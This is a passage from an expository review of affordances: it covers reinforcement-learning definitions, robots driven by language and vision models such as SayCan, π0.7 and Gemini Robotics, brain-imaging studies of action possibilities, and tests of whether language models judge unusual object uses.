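Suppose the robot in the ring follows the option "keep moving right until you reach cell 5", and the signal is 1 for every step, with no discount. From cell 4, the robot needs 1/0.8 attempts on average, so the value is 1.25. From cell 1, it needs four such moves, so the value is 5. The definition by intents treats a move to the right from either cell alike, whereas this one measures the effort of the whole journey. For the option "keep moving left until you reach cell 5", the value from cell 1 is infinite, because the robot never gets past the barrier.

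General value functions also fit Gibson's phrase "for good or ill" more easily, because they can predict outcomes that nobody intends. Graves and colleagues discuss a car turning across oncoming traffic, where the turn may be safe if made now but lead to a collision if made half a second later. If the signal is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the undiscounted prediction is the probability of a collision.

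They argue that such predictions resemble direct perception. A neural network can go from camera images to a prediction in a single pass, without first identifying objects or simulating the future step by step. But they acknowledge that their model "falls far short of a full account of direct perception". Such a prediction can also be wrong, as when the glued ball is recorded as rollable, so it is at best a perception of an affordance and not the affordance itself.

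The proposal may also be too broad. Graves and colleagues apply it to predicting the quality of a laser weld. They also describe an experiment on cats with one paralysed hind leg, in which predictions based on the healthy leg's movement determined when to stimulate the paralysed one. The system learned the walking pattern within four steps. These predictions are useful, but if every prediction about the results of behaviour is an affordance, the word means little more than "prediction". The idea has still been useful in practice, and roboticists have since used value functions to filter a language model's suggestions by what a robot can do.

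### A slider that is really a button

People also revise their judgements of what they can do when an action fails. Liao, Todi and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering Affordance*, compared people and a simulated robot on such a task. They printed a plastic widget that looked like a slider but could only be pressed. Participants said what action they thought it allowed, tried that action, and then judged again. Of 24 people, 22 first expected it to slide. All but one discovered within two to four rounds that it could be pressed.

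After the first failure, participants reported relying less on the widget's appearance and more on imagining movements. In an earlier study, the same people had given the lowest rating of three possible methods to comparing the object with their own body. This is weak evidence against body-scaled perception, since people may compare a knob with their fingers without noticing. One participant did describe considering size and shape as "very quick and automatic".

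The virtual robot had an arm with seven motors. It received a reward of 1 for operating a widget and small penalties for moving fast or staying far from the handle. After training, it succeeded on 91 per cent of trials with buttons and 95 per cent with sliders. A separate network learned to label its movements as "press" or "slide". The robot first tried to slide the deceptive widget, then gradually changed to pressing it. It needed nearly 40 policy updates to reach 90 per cent success. The gap with people is probably larger than this count shows, because the training method normally pools many attempts in each update.

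Liao and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap. The participants had used everyday objects all their lives, they could combine several methods of judging the widget, and people are good at learning from a few examples. The robot also had an advantage, since it received the exact position and dimensions of each widget and did not have to see them.

The results support the idea that people and robots can learn about affordances from reward and failure. But Liao and colleagues go further and treat the affordance itself as something a person forms and revises. They suggest that if someone fails to climb a flight of stairs, the affordance should change. On Gibson's account, the widget afforded pressing from the beginning, and only the participants' perception of that affordance changed.

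### Borrowing experience from language models

A pretrained model could supply some of the everyday experience that Liao and colleagues' robot lacked. Cherif, Kondrup and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cracking the Code of Action* with agents that operate simple web pages by mouse. At each step the agent chooses from four types of action and 1,024 screen positions, and it is rewarded only for finishing the task, so it rarely learns anything from random clicking.

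They showed GPT-4o, a model trained on text and images, a description of the task and some screenshots. The model proposed intents, picked out the relevant objects and wrote a program to find them on any screen. The intents were more general than the goal. For example, if the instruction was to click on the first tab, the intent was to click on a tab, and the agent had to learn which one. During training, the agent could choose only from the actions the program returned.

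After 1,000 steps of training, this agent was more than ten times as sample-efficient as the same agent without the program. On average, it did better than agents that learned by imitating up to 200 expert demonstrations, though agents that imitated 1,000 did better still. A program written for one task could also work for another task with the same buttons. On a task that required clicking two buttons in order, the agent without a program succeeded 3 per cent of the time, the agent with a program written for that task 16 per cent, and the agent with a program from a related task 24 per cent.

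The method fails if the program misses a necessary action, because the agent can then never try it. This happened most easily when the target was not a visible object. In one task, the agent must click on a point that bisects an angle, and the model could find no picture to search for. Cherif and colleagues also had to label five screenshots by hand for each task to select the best program.

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to agents with many tasks. They distinguish what a robot can do regardless of its task, such as picking up an uncovered block, from what makes sense only for a particular task, such as stacking that block on a blue one. An affordance is robust if the action fulfils its intent, within the tolerance, in nearly all the tasks the agent may face.

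They also calculated how much affordances could help a search. If a task requires one particular sequence of five actions and there are 20 actions to choose from, random search takes 20⁵, or 3.2 million, attempts on average. Searching only four afforded actions takes 4⁵, or 1,024, but never succeeds if a necessary action is not among them. To avoid this, the agent occasionally tries the excluded actions. They proved that it can adjust how often it does so while limiting the number of extra attempts. For sequences of five, it needs at most about 35 times as many attempts as with the best fixed rate for each task.

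In one set of experiments, a language model predicted what would happen when a simulated robot arm moved coloured blocks. A search that considered every action did not find a rewarding arrangement of three blocks within its limit of four simulations. When the language model first proposed which actions were possible, the search needed 2.75 simulations, and the robot completed the task in five steps. With a correct list of possible actions, the robot took two steps. These figures are averages over four runs. The advantage persisted with five and seven blocks.

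The researchers had told the language model what to look for. In one prompt, they explained that a block is movable only when its colour is present and "nothing is on top of it". This is nearly the whole rule for whether the robot can pick up a block, so the model mainly had to apply it to a written description of the table. Khetarpal and colleagues acknowledge that writing intents as prompts is a limitation and suggest generating programs instead, as Cherif and colleagues did.

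Their paper also includes a theorem that bears on whether skilled action needs representations. They proved that an agent that reliably achieves long sequences of goals must encode a partial model of the world, covering the actions it can perform. "Encode" means that someone could estimate transition probabilities from the agent's choices. If the agent's success rate is nearly always within 0.2 of the best possible on tasks of up to 100 steps, those estimates are typically off by about 0.06. But the theorem doesn't establish that the agent consults such a model when it acts.

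### How far this fits Gibson's idea

The definitions by intents and by general value functions both depend on the agent as well as its surroundings. Whether an intent is fulfilled depends on what the agent's actions do in those surroundings, and a general value function concerns how the agent behaves. In Gibsonian terms, the agent's effectivities affect the transition probabilities or the policy, even if nobody measures its body.

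Reinforcement learning matches Gibson's account less well on perception. A Markov decision process takes the state as given, and the robot in the ring already knows which cell it is in. Gibson wanted to explain how an animal uses the light that reaches it to detect what it can do. A network that learns affordances from images comes closer to addressing that question, but most experiments on intents give the agent coordinates or a written description, so they don't address it.

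The designers also choose the actions and usually the intents. A designer who gives the ring robot only the intent of changing cells will never learn that the barrier lets it stay put. Khetarpal and colleagues recognised in 2020 that their intents were "specified a priori" and hoped that agents could learn them. Graves and colleagues found that people also choose most signals for general value functions by hand. Cherif and colleagues used a pretrained model to make much of the choice, but they still supplied the task and the set of mouse actions. Some critics object that an agent whose designers fix its goals has no affordances of its own.

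Rewards alone do not supply the missing benefit and harm. A designer can reward the ring robot for reaching cell 5 or cell 2, but reaching either cell makes no difference to its survival. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) built a simulated agent whose body wears out. The agent learns how different ways of speaking affect a partner's willingness to protect it. They call these possibilities "linguistic affordances". When damage to the body persisted, the agent's choice of words affected its survival. When the experimenters kept resetting the body, its words still influenced the partner but no longer affected its survival. However, the health it tries to preserve is a variable that Chen and Chen wrote into the simulation.

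## Robots that use pretrained language and vision models to judge what can be done

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) combined a language model with a value function in a system called SayCan. A language model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest using a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot has none and couldn't operate one. A value function can estimate whether a particular robot will manage to pick up a sponge, but it contains no information about what sponges are good for.

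### Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

The SayCan robot had wheels, one arm and a two-fingered gripper. It could choose from a list of short skills, each with a label such as "find a sponge". For each skill, the system computed two probabilities. PaLM, a large language model from Google, estimated how likely the label was to be the right next step for the instruction. A value function estimated how likely the robot was to complete the skill from its current situation, given what its camera showed. The robot carried out the skill for which the product of these probabilities was highest. The system then added that skill's label to the language model's text and repeated the calculation until "done" scored highest.

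Suppose a drink has spilled and there is no sponge in view. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3, because picking up a sponge sounds more like cleaning. But the value function gives picking up a sponge a 0.1 chance of success, and finding one a 0.9 chance. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. Once it is in front of the sponge, the chance of picking it up rises, and that skill can then have the highest product.

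Each attempt earned 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the value function gives a probability of success, much as Graves and colleagues' prediction gives a probability of collision. For the skills that the robot practised, three people watched a video of each attempt, which counted as a success if at least two of them agreed that it had succeeded.

SayCan uses separate numbers for two things that Koffka combined in the postbox's demand character. Only the language model's number depends on what somebody wants, so only the value function's number estimates an affordance in Gibson's sense. Multiplying the two numbers gives something closer to an invitation.

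As in Şahin and colleagues' formula, the robot's body has no variable of its own. It enters the calculation through the value function, which was trained on attempts by that robot, some of them simulated. Some skills were learned by imitating human demonstrations, which worked better at the time than learning from reward, but their value functions still came from reinforcement learning. The estimates for those skills were therefore slightly indirect, because they predicted how well a different controller would do in the same body.

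Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it chose a correct sequence of skills for 84 per cent of the instructions, and the robot completed 74 per cent. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 per cent. Without the value functions, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67 per cent. The drop was steepest for 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan planned seven of these correctly, compared with two for the language model alone. These results are now mainly of historical interest because both language models and robot controllers have improved greatly since 2022.

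Multiplying the two numbers can make the robot choose an easy but nearly useless step over a hard but necessary one, and better models would not fix this. Suppose the only useful step is to open a jammed drawer, which the language model rates at 0.9 and the value function at 0.05. Going to the table gets 0.05 for usefulness and 0.95 for chance of success. The products are 0.045 and 0.0475, so the robot goes to the table. The scores also cover only one skill at a time. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them because errors built up over the sequence of movements.

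### Marking where to act

SayCan can choose only from its list of skills. Many later systems instead use a vision-language model, trained on images and text together, to mark on a camera image where the robot should act. A separate controller then moves the arm. For example, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini Robotics-ER model, when shown a coffee mug, could propose a two-fingered grasp on the handle and a safe path towards it.

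*Robobench* (2025), a set of tests for such models, distinguishes three kinds of mark. A contact point shows where to grip an apple, a trajectory shows how a drawer will move when it opens, and a base position shows where a wheeled robot should stand to use a microwave. *AffordanceVLA* (2026) instead predicts which object to act on, where to touch it and how to move, as an explicit step between understanding the instruction and producing the movement.

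A mark on an image gives only a direction, so the robot also needs to know the distance. Suppose the camera has a focal length of 600 pixels and the model marks a mug handle 150 pixels to the right of the centre. If a depth sensor puts the handle 80 cm ahead, it is 80 × 150/600, or 20 cm, to the right, and about 82 cm away in a straight line. A robot with a 90 cm arm mounted beside the camera can reach it, but one with a 70 cm arm can't. The model may mark the same pixel for both robots, in which case only the controller takes the robot's body into account.

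Some researchers want the marks to be independent of the body, because the largest supply of examples shows people, not robots. In *VLAff*, Oh, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026) reconstruct hands and scenes in 3D from first-person videos. Their model learns from these to produce a grasp, a trajectory and a heatmap of where to touch an object. Software then converts these outputs into robot movements. They call the results "embodiment-agnostic" affordances.

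Gibson would consider that phrase a contradiction. It comes closest to fitting the trajectory, because a drawer slides along the same rails whoever pulls it. The grasp depends much more on the hand or gripper, and no single base position suits every robot, because one with a short arm has to park closer to the microwave.

Another option is to describe the robot's body to the model in words. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models a picture and a robot's physical limits, and asked them to point to objects the robot could safely handle. One robot could carry up to 10 kg with one arm and up to 20 kg with both. To answer correctly, a model has to estimate the objects' weights from their appearance and compare them with the stated limits, much as Warren's participants compared steps with their legs.

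Across 164 pairs of limits and pictures, even the best model pointed to at least one forbidden object 38.6 per cent of the time, and the worst 75 per cent. Errors were most common when the limit concerned the shape or type of the gripper. In one case, the robot had a simple clamp and could not hold objects that would swing round because their weight was off-centre. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose unsafe places to grip the object.

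The measure counts only forbidden choices, so a model that pointed at nothing would get a perfect score. Counting the safe objects that the models missed could raise the error rate. But the researchers designed the pictures to be difficult and kept only those with at least one forbidden object. Models did better with more time to reason, and better still after training on examples of such limits. In July 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reported significant gains for a newer model on tests of whether it follows physical constraints.

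### From pictures and words to movement

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without producing marks in between. *HWAM* (2026) traces the approach back through RT-2, a 2023 model that encoded a robot's movements as tokens, the units in which language models process text. A model that already related words to pictures could then be trained to produce movements too.

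*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a model of this kind that the company Physical Intelligence published in April 2026. A network with four billion adjustable numbers, pretrained on images and text, processes views from up to four cameras, the current positions of the robot's joints, and text such as "peel vegetables". A smaller network refines random noise in five steps into a sequence of 50 movement commands, which lasts one second at 50 commands a second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then produces a new sequence from fresh images.

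The model learns to reproduce the movements in its data, which come mostly from robots controlled by people or earlier models. Training does not require it to state that a handle is graspable. If the gripper closes around the handle, an observer can say that the robot has responded to an affordance, as with the wheeled robot that learned which laser scans preceded a collision.

π0.7 does have an optional component that comes closer to stating one. A second network can draw a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, for instance with the gripper on the fridge handle. Ai and colleagues added these pictures because the instruction "open the fridge door" leaves out how to grasp the handle. The picture shows a particular robot using the affordance, so it includes the body in a way that a heatmap does not.

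A model that only outputs movements also can't report that a task is impossible. If someone told the robot to lift a piano, the network would still produce 50 commands. It can perform many actions that a scene affords without assessing whether a given action is afforded. According to Parada (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Google DeepMind's robots therefore use two models, one that produces the movements and another that plans, monitors progress and can ask a person for help. A new benchmark tests whether the planning model can predict if a task is possible, which is close to what SayCan's value functions estimated.

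π0.7 gets its information about the robot's body mainly from the camera images and the joint positions. Its sample prompt includes the task, the desired speed and quality, and whether the commands should control the joints or the gripper's position, but it gives no measurements of the robot. The network has to learn from its data which movements suit which body. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes the body more explicitly, in text that covers the robot's arms, its possible commands and how many it accepts each second. To use a different robot, an engineer replaces the description and leaves the network unchanged.

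### New rooms and new tasks

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. Across 14 scenarios, each with three to six consecutive instructions, the model followed far more of the instructions than its two predecessors did. It also completed several short tasks for which nobody had collected robot data, such as scooping rice into a cooker and pressing the plunger of a French press. Success rates were often above 90 per cent for tasks in the training data, and between 60 and 80 per cent for new tasks or new pairings of a task with a robot.

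π0.7 had more trouble with longer tasks. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, but it could when a person talked it through the steps. The robot did about as well when a planner trained on those spoken instructions replaced the person. The planner had learned which steps to take and in what order, while the model could already make the movements for each step.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always tell what is new to the model. The training data are so varied that a similar movement may appear under another label, and the model may be "remixing" skills it already has. This makes the results weaker evidence that the model can discover unfamiliar affordances, but it matters less to someone who only needs the robot to complete the task.

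New movements seem to be harder for these models than new scenery. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports an earlier model's average progress score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks. The model scored 0.83 under familiar conditions, 0.81 when the scene looked different, and 0.54 when the robot had to adapt its actions.

### New bodies

The shirt-folding test in *π0.7* is the most striking case of transfer between robots. Nearly all the folding data came from a small two-armed robot. The team then had the model fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, heavier and mounted at the sides of the table. Nobody had collected any laundry data with these arms, but the model succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Ten experienced operators, controlling the arms remotely and also using them to fold shirts for the first time, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time.

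The people were making their first attempts and would presumably improve with practice. The larger arms were not new to the model either, since its training data included other tasks on them, such as organising plastic food containers. The test therefore shows that the model can transfer a task it learned on one robot to another it was trained to use for other tasks, but not how it would perform on a robot absent from the data.

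How the robot folded is more relevant to affordances than how often it succeeded. Operators of the small robot usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. With the larger arms, the model grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits their position better. In another task, operators of the small robot held a bag open with one arm and put a shirt in with the other, whereas a single UR5e arm under the model's control lifted the shirt and placed it in the bag. Ai and colleagues attribute this difference to the UR5e's greater reach. But a single arm could not have copied the operators' two-armed method, so the test cannot separate the effect of reach from that of the missing arm.

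Google DeepMind (2025) reports similar transfer with Gemini Robotics 1.5, which could control the humanoid Apollo and a pair of Franka arms in tasks that the training data included only for the two-armed ALOHA 2 robot. Its successor, Gemini Robotics 2, controls a humanoid's whole body, including its legs. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the company's success rates for one trained model on three combinations of robot and hand.

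| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 humanoid with Inspire hands | Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking things up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 humanoid with SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Using a dustpan | 32% |
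| Two Franka arms with two-fingered grippers | Inserting parts precisely | 89.6% |
| | Sorting tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

The figures for the SharpaWave hands are all multiples of 4 per cent, which would fit 25 attempts at each task. With so few attempts, the differences between 32 and 44 per cent could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two bulb tasks could not. The same hand nearly always took the bulb out but usually failed to put it in, and a map that marked the bulb as "turnable" would miss that difference. The table doesn't show which body is best, because each one did different tasks.

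A model still needs new data for a robot it has never encountered. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports results for a smaller model on two robots that were new to it. As the training data for each task increased, success rose from 6.7 to 53.3 per cent on the SO101 and from 24.4 to 75.6 per cent on a robot made by Dexmate. The previous version had reached only 6.7 and 33.3 per cent, respectively. According to Parada, adapting the model to a new two-armed robot typically takes fewer than 200 examples.

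Pretraining on other robots reduces how much a model still has to learn to control a new one. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) pretrained a model on only two types of robot, a single Franka arm and a two-armed AgileX, which gave it a better starting point for learning to control a humanoid it had not seen in pretraining. Physical Intelligence likewise expects its customers to supply data, and since October 2026 it has let them upload recordings from their own robots and adjust its models to fit.

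### Judging the same objects for different robots

*Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* (Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez, 2026) kept the objects the same and changed the robot to test whether GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 take the robot's body into account. The researchers showed the models videos and pictures containing 100 kinds of object, from books to metal rods, and described one of seven robots in a few sentences. One was a humanoid with "the same capabilities as a human". The other six were small cylinders on wheels, each with a different ability: scooping, pushing, lifting, cutting, picking or collecting. The models had to name the objects in view and what the robot could do with them.

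Scores were moderate, and most of the errors were omissions. Gemini had the best average F1 score for the six cylinders, at 0.5, and Claude had the best for the humanoid, at 0.53. F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct answers, FP the number of wrong answers and FN the number of omissions. For example, if a robot can push ten objects and the model names four of them and nothing else, F1 is 8/14, or 0.57.

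For the humanoid, the models often suggested things that people do, such as throwing a tennis ball or squeezing a soft toy, and left out pushing and lifting. Jones and colleagues see this as a bias from training data about people. But a humanoid with human abilities can throw a tennis ball, so these answers were correct but not among the three actions that the researchers scored. The models made far fewer such suggestions for the cylinders, for which they would have been mistakes, so a short description of the body was enough to rule out most of the human uses.

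The models had more trouble with the conditions attached to an ability. The lifting robot could lift only things it could get underneath, yet GPT-5 and Claude listed objects lying on the floor. The cutting robot could cut only paper, plastic or wood, yet all three models listed things like golf balls, screwdrivers and paint pots. The description left some room for argument, since the outside of a golf ball is usually plastic. In both cases the models seem to have relied on the verb and neglected the rest of the sentence.

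People can also overlook what their own bodies contribute to an action. When they unscrew a bottle cap, for example, they may not notice that their other hand keeps the bottle from turning. *RoboGene* (2026), a system that generates practice tasks for robots, instructs a language model to reject this task for a one-armed robot unless something holds the bottle.

Jones and colleagues' cylinders differed more in their tools than in their size, so a model could do fairly well by matching each tool to suitable objects without comparing any lengths. A stricter test could follow Warren's method by keeping the same video and changing the robot's size limit. The scooping robot could take objects up to 30 cm wide. If the limit were 10 cm instead, the model should drop a football from its list but keep a tennis ball.

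## Tests of affordance knowledge in brains, vision networks and language models

Researchers can test a model's verbal judgement by asking it which objects a robot could scoop up. They can also look inside a brain or a neural network for activity that varies with what a scene affords, or check whether an animal or machine succeeds when it acts. Success on one kind of test doesn't guarantee success on another. Someone who has never ridden a bicycle can correctly say that a path is good for cycling. And an experimenter may be able to tell from a network's activity that a photograph shows a lake fit for swimming, even if the network doesn't use that information.

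### Two reaches at once

In 2007 the neuroscientist Paul Cisek proposed the affordance competition hypothesis, which holds that the brain starts preparing several possible actions before choosing between them. These half-prepared actions compete, and incoming evidence strengthens one until it wins. Cisek was arguing against a traditional view that *Limb apraxia and the “affordance competition hypothesis”* describes as a series of stages: perception builds a representation of the world, a cognitive system uses it to make a decision, and the motor system turns the decision into a movement. *Sensory-Motor Modulations of EEG Event-Related Potentials Reflect Walking-Related Macro-Affordances* locates the preparation of competing actions mainly in the dorsal fronto-parietal network, a set of regions in the upper part of the brain that turn sensory information into possible movements.

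The best-known evidence comes from recordings that Cisek and John Kalaska made in monkeys' dorsal premotor cortex, a region involved in preparing reaches. As *Should I stay or should I go?* recounts, the monkey first saw two cues in opposite directions, either of which might be the target. After a delay, another cue showed which one was correct without pointing to it. During the delay, the cells' activity indicated both directions. After the final cue, activity for the correct reach grew and activity for the other faded. If monkeys decided first and planned afterwards, the cells should not have indicated either direction before the final cue.

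These results have another possible explanation, because the researchers averaged activity over many trials. If a monkey guessed left on half the trials and right on the other half, and prepared only the reach it guessed, the average would still show both reaches, each at half strength. Brian Dekleva and colleagues argued in 2018 that monkeys plan one reach at a time. *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* notes this alternative but also lists other studies that favour parallel plans. In one, a monkey could respond with either an eye movement or a reach. One region of its parietal cortex encoded both options, while another encoded only the option it chose.

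Human behaviour also fits the idea of competition. *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* reports that people took longer to start reaching when they had to choose between two targets than when they had only one, but were better at stopping the reach. Competition could explain both effects. Suppose a movement starts when activity for it reaches 100 units. Activity for a single prepared reach might sit at 70, while activity for two reaches that suppress each other might sit at 50 each. With two targets, activity has further to rise, so the movement starts later and a stop signal has more time to work. Calderon, Van Opstal and colleagues (2018), in *Task-Relevant Information Modulates Primary Motor Cortex Activity Before Movement Onset*, adapted the monkey experiments for a brain scanner and found that information about which action to choose affected people's motor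 cortex before they moved.

These experiments study how the brain chooses among a few actions that the experimenter has already picked out. They don't show that the brain prepares every action its surroundings afford, or how it determines that something is reachable in the first place. Neuroscientists also say that the brain "specifies" a reach when it sets the movement's direction and distance, but this use of the word is unrelated to Gibson's idea that light specifies a surface.

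### Affordances as parts of a predictive model

Cisek has since helped to extend the hypothesis to actions that are not yet possible. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, describe affordances as "elements of a predictive model of action possibilities". They define a world model as a set of hidden states of the environment together with a way of predicting how an action would change them. A monkey that sees fruit out of reach can predict that walking along the branch will make the fruit reachable, and can choose to walk in order to gain that affordance. Likewise, a boxer steps forward to bring an opponent within range of a jab.

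On this account, the dorsal visual pathway works out which actions are possible, and the ventral pathway and frontal regions supply most of the information for choosing between them. The dorsal pathway seems to contain partly separate circuits for actions such as reaching, climbing and feeding. Pezzulo and colleagues compare this arrangement to behaviour-based robots, which have a separate routine for each kind of action. In their view, the brain's regulation of hunger, temperature and pain also supplies a standard of good and bad that no designer has to write. That would provide the "for good or ill" that learning robots mostly lack.

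Calling an affordance part of a model puts it in the head, as Vera and Simon did. In Gibson's sense, whether the fruit will be within reach from the end of the branch doesn't depend on what the monkey predicts. We can keep the substance of the proposal by saying that the brain predicts affordances. An ecological psychologist could still object to the predictions, but they are most useful where direct perception helps least, as when the light now reaching the monkey comes from fruit it can't yet reach.

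Some evidence suggests that brains also track available actions in more abstract settings. *Action information is integrated into entorhinal representations of conceptual space* (2026) examined the entorhinal cortex, which helps animals navigate. On the right side, activity patterns were more alike for states that allowed similar actions, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps between the states. The effect was modest and did not appear on the left side.

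Pezzulo and colleagues contrast this with current AI, which often learns from text first and from action later. They admit that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential. The contrast therefore justifies testing systems trained on pictures and text, but not assuming that they will fail.

### Six ways of moving through a photograph

In *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (2025), Clemens Bartnik, Iris Groen and colleagues studied six ways of getting about: walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating and climbing. *Humans and CNNs see differently* (Bartnik and Groen, 2023), an early report of the project, describes the 231 eye-level photographs they collected, split equally between indoor, natural outdoor and built outdoor scenes. About 22 people judged each photograph for each of five properties: its possible actions, objects, materials,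 overall layout and type of place. Then 12 volunteers looked at 90 of the photographs in a scanner. In different sessions, they reported the possible actions, reported the objects, or did an unrelated task at the centre of the screen.

Brain activity and action labels come in different units, so the researchers compared them indirectly. They first calculated how different each pair of photographs was according to people's judgements. Suppose everyone says that a path affords walking and cycling, that a road affords walking, cycling and driving, and that a lake affords swimming and boating. The distance between two scenes is one minus the correlation between their action labels, which is 0.29 for the path and the road and 1.5 for the path and the lake. The researchers then calculated a second distance for each of the 4,005 pairs formed by the 90 photographs, using the pattern of activity in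 a brain region, and checked whether pairs that were far apart on one measure were also far apart on the other.

Activity in all three brain regions known to respond strongly to scenes reflected possible actions to some extent, and matched them better than it matched the other four properties. People's judgements of possible actions also differed from those four properties, which correlated with one another at 0.61 on average but with possible actions at only 0.3. The 2025 paper concludes that these regions represent ways of moving independently of objects, materials and type of place, and regardless of the volunteers' task.

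Based on this study, the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025) describes affordances as "a measurable property of our brains", but the scanner measured activity that varies with the affordances people report. This activity could help someone decide where to walk, but the rest of the brain doesn't necessarily use a pattern just because an experimenter can read it. Showing that it does would require interfering with the region and seeing whether people's choices changed. The labels are also averages over a group, so they can't capture the difference between a lake's affordances for a swimmer and for someone who can't swim.

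Other studies have looked at timing, which bears on whether people take in a scene's features before its affordances. *Temporal misalignment in scene perception* (2025), a follow-up that recorded electrical activity from the scalp, found that a distinct signal for possible ways of moving appeared within 200 milliseconds. *Early spatiotemporal dynamics of navigational affordance coding in the dorsal visual cortex* (2026) replicated an earlier finding that a scene-selective region encodes the paths people could take through a scene, and found that the signal emerged early and tended to be strongest in the dorsal part of early visual cortex. But *Visual features are processed before navigational affordances in the human brain* (2024) reports that the features come first.

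That order fits Gibson's 1966 view that observers detect an object's properties before its uses, but it doesn't rule out his 1979 view, which was about what people notice. Cells that respond to edges and textures could come first in the brain without anyone being aware of edges and textures first.

### What the vision networks missed

Bartnik and Groen gave the same 90 photographs to three networks trained to name types of place: AlexNet, ResNet18 and ResNet50. For each network they used the layer that best matched people's judgements. The networks matched judgements of overall layout most closely, and judgements of possible actions much less closely than those of any other property. The 2025 paper added networks trained on objects and on a range of other visual tasks, with much the same result. Training networks directly on action labels, or using numerical codes for descriptions of the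 possible actions, brought the models closer to people's judgements, but none matched them fully. According to the university, the team also tried GPT-4, which was worse than people at predicting possible actions.

A low correlation doesn't show that a network lacks the information. In a layer of 1,000 units, ten might reliably indicate whether there is water to swim in, while the other 990 respond to colour and texture. Distances calculated from all 1,000 would mostly reflect colour and texture, but a simple program that read only the ten could still classify every lake correctly. The method therefore measures how prominent a distinction is in the network's activity, and swimming is unsurprisingly not prominent in a network trained to tell kitchens from corridors.

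In 2017 Michael Bonner and Russell Epstein found that activity in one of the scene regions reflects where people can walk, and in a follow-up study they linked this activity to a network trained to name types of place. Bartnik and Groen suggest that differences in the range of actions and environments tested may explain the disagreement. Bonner and Epstein used indoor scenes and considered only walking, which depends largely on where the floor and doorways are. A network has to respond to the surface as well as the layout to tell a canal from a road.

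Groen explains the gap by saying that people connect what they see with their experience of a physical world, whereas AI models "only exist in a computer". This may be right, but the comparison doesn't test it, because none of the networks had a body and they differed in what they had learned to label. To find out what a body contributes, researchers would need to compare similar networks, some trained by acting and others on recordings or labels of the same scenes. In the scalp recordings, the networks matched the brain's early responses well, but mainly because both reflected simple image features. The networks had little in common with the brain's later signal for possible actions.

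### Drying feet with a shirt

Language offers a different test, because a sentence can describe a use that hardly anyone has written about. In 2000 Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson wrote 18 short scenarios of this kind. In one, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and dries his feet with his towel, his shirt or his glasses, depending on the version. A shirt is an unusual choice but would work, while glasses would not. People rated the workable uses as much more sensible than the unworkable ones.

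Glenberg and Robertson compared these ratings with latent semantic analysis, a method that represents words as close together if they occur in similar contexts. They had chosen the objects so that "shirt" and "glasses" scored as equally unrelated to the rest of the story. The experiment shows that people use something this method does not capture. It doesn't rule out that other statistics of word use would be enough, since a better method might find a difference in the same texts.

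Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, repeated the test with the neural language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. They measured how unexpected the object word was under each model as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives the word. A probability of 1 in 64 scores 6 bits, and 1 in 1,024 scores 10. A model sensitive to what objects afford should give "glasses" a higher score than "shirt". Only GPT-3, by far the largest of the three, gave scores that differed reliably between workable and unworkable uses.

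They also collected new ratings from 123 students, each of whom saw only one version of each scenario. GPT-3's better measure explained 13 per cent of the variation in these ratings, while whether the object would work explained 34 per cent. Jones and colleagues concluded that people use more than the statistics of language to understand such sentences. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), a workshop report, gives Glenberg's explanation that people simulate the action with the sensory and motor systems they would use to perform it. In one of his examples, fanning a fire with a map is easier to imagine than fanning it with a rock.

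The gap between GPT-3 and the students may have arisen because GPT-3 lacked knowledge about shirts, or because the measure missed knowledge that the model had. The measure relied on word probabilities, which depend on what people tend to write, so a workable use can still get a low probability. Asking a model whether a shirt would dry someone's feet tests its judgement more directly. Newer models can answer such questions, but a fair rerun would need new scenarios, because the original ones were published in 2000 and may appear in training data along with the answers.

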